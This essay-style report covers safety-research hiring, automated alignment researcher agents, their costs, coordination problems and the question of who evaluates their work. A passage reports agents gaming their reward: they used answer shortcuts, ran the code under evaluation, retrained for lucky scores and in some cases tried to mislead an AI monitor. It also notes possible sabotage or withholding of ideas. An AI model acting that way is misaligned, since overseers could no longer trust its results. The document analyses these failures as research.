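Hiring takes up senior staff's time, so labs would like to use short tests, but MATS data suggest that at least one common kind is a poor guide to later performance. Applicants who did well on a standard coding test were more likely to get in, but across three cohorts, the scores of those admitted had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings. This may be partly because most of them had already done fairly well on the test. MATS's analysis still recommended giving the test little or no weight.

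Some employers use longer tests, but these can also exclude good people. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, the study of experienced professionals trying to enter the field, one person said that in-person tests lasting several days are hard for candidates who need a visa or can't take time off. Another praised technology companies that make an offer to the first candidate who meets every requirement. That saves months, but it works only if the employer can write down the requirements, which is easier for a software engineering job than for a research job that requires good taste.

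A fellowship is in effect a work trial lasting several months. The employer sees how someone handles a whole project, and the candidate gets paid and may publish a paper even if no job follows. Anthropic's high hiring rate suggests the company finds this useful. But a fellow has to work full-time for four months with no promise of a job, and Anthropic can't currently sponsor visas for the programme. Someone with a family and a secure senior post elsewhere has much more to lose than a recent graduate. The pilot was meant mainly for mid-career professionals, yet a trial this long may put off many of the experienced people safety teams most need.

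## Do AI research agents remove the limits or move them?

A lab that can't hire enough safety researchers could give some of the work to automated alignment researchers, AI agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments. The lab doesn't need to recruit them and can run as many copies as its computing budget allows. How much this helps depends on which parts of the work still need people.

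### Nine agents against two researchers

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Researchers can study a small version of this problem by having a weak model, in place of humans, train a stronger one. A training method scores 0 if the strong model ends up no better than the weak model, and 1 if it performs as well as it could. For example, if the weak model answers 50% of questions correctly and the strong model could reach 90%, a method that gets the strong model to 70% scores 0.5.

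Two human researchers spent seven days refining four promising methods from earlier research and scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days and scored 0.97. The copies chose their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared their findings on a forum. Their 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, roughly what Anthropic spends on an average employee in five or six days.

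The agents' best method also worked on other kinds of task, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Their second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the strong model worse at coding. Anthropic then tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and found no statistically significant improvement. That was a single early trial with a simple scoring method, but Anthropic also noted that agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

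Copies of one model also tend to duplicate each other's work, as human researchers do. To prevent this, Anthropic gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without different starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and scored a little under 0.69. Prescribing a detailed workflow also hurt their progress.

### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten known problems to fix, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, wrote up a method and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests, and the agent used the score to plan its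 next attempt.

Each method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the model's original result and a perfect one. The agents scored between 26% and 96%, depending on the problem. Their best methods also worked on unseen tests and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the problems. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, according to Anthropic. But the 20% is an average over six people's proposals, while the agents could pick the best of about 150 attempts. Their best method beat the best human proposal by only 20%. The humans also couldn't test and revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison, and suggest agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

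The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, the same as 6.4 hours of one researcher's time, though this leaves out the cost of the computers that trained the models.

The agents' methods may be harder to use in a product than their scores suggest. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but their check could miss a drop of about 11 points. Models got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. No single drop was statistically significant, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop in every case. A company would probably not accept such a loss in its main model.

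Another test was closer to a lab's real work. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to fix all ten problems at once in an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. It made more than 50 attempts in about 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The scores came from an automated audit, in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour and grades the response. Sonnet 5 had used the same audit to choose its best attempt, so a different test might show a larger difference between that attempt and the released version.

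### How much of the everyday work AI does

Jan Leike, who now works on alignment at Anthropic, reported in *Alignment is not solved* that Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code by early 2026, whereas people had written most of it at the start of 2025. Claude could also run standard jobs, such as evaluations, mostly on its own, and it did most of the reading of model transcripts.

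In an informal poll in late 2025, alignment managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If output is proportional to headcount, the tools were raising output per person by 11% to 33%. If the returns exponent, λ, is 0.6, losing a quarter of the staff reduces output by only 16%, and the implied gain from the tools is 7% to 19%. These gains are surprisingly small for tools that wrote almost all the code. Perhaps coding had taken up only a modest part of researchers' time, or perhaps managers were reluctant to give up colleagues for software.

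The benefit has probably grown since then. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the conclusions of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably caused most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, although Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks a shortage of compute could slow it later.

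Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The conclusions are also about progress in making models more capable, and safety research may have sped up by a different amount.

### What agents can do without a score

AI agents are much better at tasks with checkable answers than at tasks that need judgement. METR reported that the abilities needed for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

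In both of Anthropic's experiments, agents tried to raise an automatic score. The evidence that agents can outperform experienced researchers, or make up for weak research taste by trying many ideas, is therefore limited to tasks with such a score. Anthropic said it had chosen the April task because it was unusually easy to automate.

The same restriction applies to a striking result from Chen and colleagues. They started 30 runs from human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. This suggests that agents may not need a senior researcher's ideas once they have a well-designed score to improve. But before the agents started, people had already done much of a senior researcher's work by choosing the ten problems and the tests, and by checking about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each test before accepting it.

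Leike acknowledges that his team spent much of 2025 on hard tasks without clear answers and made little progress. He still thinks labs can work around this by having agents try many ideas, including ones a researcher with good taste would reject, and then repeat the most interesting experiments several times. He adds that decisions requiring taste take up only a very small part of his team's time.

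The share of a team's time spent choosing questions and checking results would grow as agents took over the rest of the work. Suppose a team spends 10% of its time on these two jobs, and agents do everything else instantly. By Amdahl's law, the team could work ten times as fast, and its members would spend all their time choosing and checking. Hiring another person good at those two jobs would become more valuable, while hiring someone to run experiments would add almost nothing.

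### Who checks the agents' research?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that difficulty in evaluating research could prevent labs from automating alignment work safely. A lab that can tell good research from bad can train its agents on those judgements and correct their mistakes. Without that ability, a lab may reward its agents for cheating or be unable to interpret their results.

Carlsmith thinks the difficulty of evaluating research depends on its kind. Tasks with a measurable score to improve are the easiest to evaluate. Ordinary empirical science is harder, but people have a good record of judging it through experiments. Conceptual research is the hardest, because people can often judge it only by thinking about the argument, and they already disagree about which existing alignment research is good. He is fairly optimistic about automating empirical work, and hopes labs can use it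 to develop better ways of evaluating the rest.

People can judge research by its results or by the process that produced it. Researchers usually have good reason to believe that a colleague is trying to do honest work, but they have less reason to believe this of an AI agent, so they must examine its results more carefully. An agent with goals of its own could sabotage its research or withhold its best ideas, though Carlsmith thinks evaluation would be a serious problem even without such deception.

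Agents cheated in both of Anthropic's experiments. In April, one agent found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignore the weak teacher. Another agent ran the code that the strong model was supposed to judge, then read off the result. In the later study, Chen and colleagues identified cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 cases the agent retrained the same model to get a better score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the AI monitor that reviewed its plans.

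Researchers caught these attempts partly because the rules were clear and the agents often described their plans in their reasoning. Neither may be true of harder research or future models. The number of results is also a problem. If a person needed two hours to check each of the 150 or so methods for one alignment failure, checking them all would take about 300 hours, while the five agents would have spent 240 hours producing them.

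Having agents check one another reduces this burden but may leave some mistakes undetected. A reader commenting on Leike's essay pointed out that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes. Copies of the same model, or closely related models, may share mistakes. Agents seem to make similar choices, since 98% of their methods for reducing sycophancy used the same published technique. That technique worked, but the same habit would be harmful if the literature favoured a bad method.

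### Will there be enough future seniors?

In interviews in late 2025, employers told MATS Research that senior engineers used AI tools far more effectively than juniors. The seniors could tell when an AI had designed code badly and explain how to fix it. Juniors often accepted bad code that someone later had to rewrite. Employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. Newer models may need less correction, but the interviews suggest that AI tools first increase the value of senior engineers, who are already scarce.

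If labs hire fewer juniors, fewer people will gain the experience to become senior. In the earlier model of mentorship, a team with three juniors per senior grew by 31% a year. If nothing else changes, growth falls to 7% with one junior per senior. With one junior for every two seniors, the number of seniors slowly shrinks.

Agents could also make training faster. A junior whose projects take one month instead of four sees 12 results a year instead of three, and so gets more practice judging which ideas are worth pursuing. If this shortened training from three years to two, a team with one junior per senior would grow by 14% a year. But juniors will learn little about choosing questions if they let an agent choose for them.

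A lab that wants more senior researchers may therefore need to hire junior ones, even when agents could do the juniors' current work more cheaply. But a single lab has less incentive to do this than the field as a whole does, because the people it trains can leave for a competitor.

### Do teams of agents have coordination costs?

Agents working together also have to exchange information and avoid repeating each other's work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The study tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, and gave teams the same total amount of computing as single agents.

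On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but results varied widely by task. In financial analysis, where agents could study separate sources at the same time, a team with a coordinator did 80.8% better. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, where each step depended on the last, agents that worked separately and pooled their answers did 70% worse. Teams also tended not to help when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. As models improve, single agents will pass that level on more tasks.

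In tests by Kim and colleagues, coordination grew faster than team size. Reasoning steps rose roughly as team size to the power 1.7, so going from five agents to ten would roughly triple them. Under a fixed budget, this leaves each agent little capacity for its own work, though the problem would be smaller for a lab that bought more compute for every extra agent. The tests also used no more than nine agents, and the newest models date from 2025.

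*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) tested up to 32 agents on building web applications. The amount of text each agent processed was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams. This measures resource use, not software quality, so it is only a loose parallel to Brooks's law. The researchers also tried an arrangement that Brooks had recommended for people, in which specialists work around a central coordinator. It produced software of similar quality to other arrangements for a similar amount of text, but took longer.

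Much larger projects have succeeded when agents could work from a shared plan. Dozens of Claude agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to Anthropic. Their first attempts failed because they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic gave them a shared map of which theorems depended on which. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line program that translates code into machine instructions, at a cost of $20,000.

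In both projects, a computer could test the agents' work. An agent can safely build on a theorem that a proof checker has accepted, even if it doesn't know how another agent proved it. But to rely safely on another agent's judgement that an alignment method will still work on future models, it would need to understand the reasoning behind that judgement. These successes are therefore weak evidence about whether dozens of agents could coordinate on conceptual research.

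Sharing results can also be worth the effort. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where agents posted their findings, the share of the sycophancy gap that the agents closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the true effect could be quite different.

### Why a team of agents can be less safe than one

Dividing work among agents can also leave nobody responsible for the safety of the finished product. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models build a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to decide which goal mattered more. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers,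 running each arrangement about 30 times per model.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points below that of the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about five and one for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at three points, and ranged from 12 to 17 for the other models. A lab therefore can't assume that a model that behaves well alone will behave well in a team, or that a more capable model will solve the problem.

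Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix it. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but less of the gap on the news task. Many agents kept to their own part of the program even when they saw a problem elsewhere.

Group chats and reviews by other agents did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any part of it. Making one agent responsible resembles naming an owner for a human project. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, on tasks that forced a choice between safety and another goal, so their results don't show how often research teams would run into this problem.

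### Can safety research keep pace?

In his December 2025 interview with Wiblin, Rohin Shah said he expects safety research to largely keep pace if AI greatly accelerates work on capabilities. Much alignment research consists of finding what goes wrong in current models, predicting what will go wrong in the next few, and fixing it with ordinary machine learning. An agent that can do capabilities research should therefore be able to do this too, provided the company devotes enough compute to it. Shah expects the two kinds of research to differ less in the future than they do today. He worries more about governance, which needs different skills and where practitioners may not want to rely on AI.

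Chen and colleagues think safety research could fall behind capabilities research because its experiments may be slower. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about 30 minutes to train. But some dangerous behaviour may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and researchers may need many such runs to measure it. Each fix would then take much longer to test, while capabilities researchers might still get quick feedback.

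Shah is most likely to be right about problems that people can already observe and measure. If the most important remaining safety work is conceptual, as Carlsmith thinks some of it is, agents could speed up capabilities research for years before anyone trusts them with that work. A lab could reduce this risk by having its senior researchers use the time agents save them to develop better tests.

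More research also doesn't increase the number of safety changes a developer can make to a production model at once. If Google DeepMind can make only a few at a time, agents that produce hundreds of promising fixes will mostly give it more to choose from. The agents would help more by speeding up the checks for unwanted side effects.
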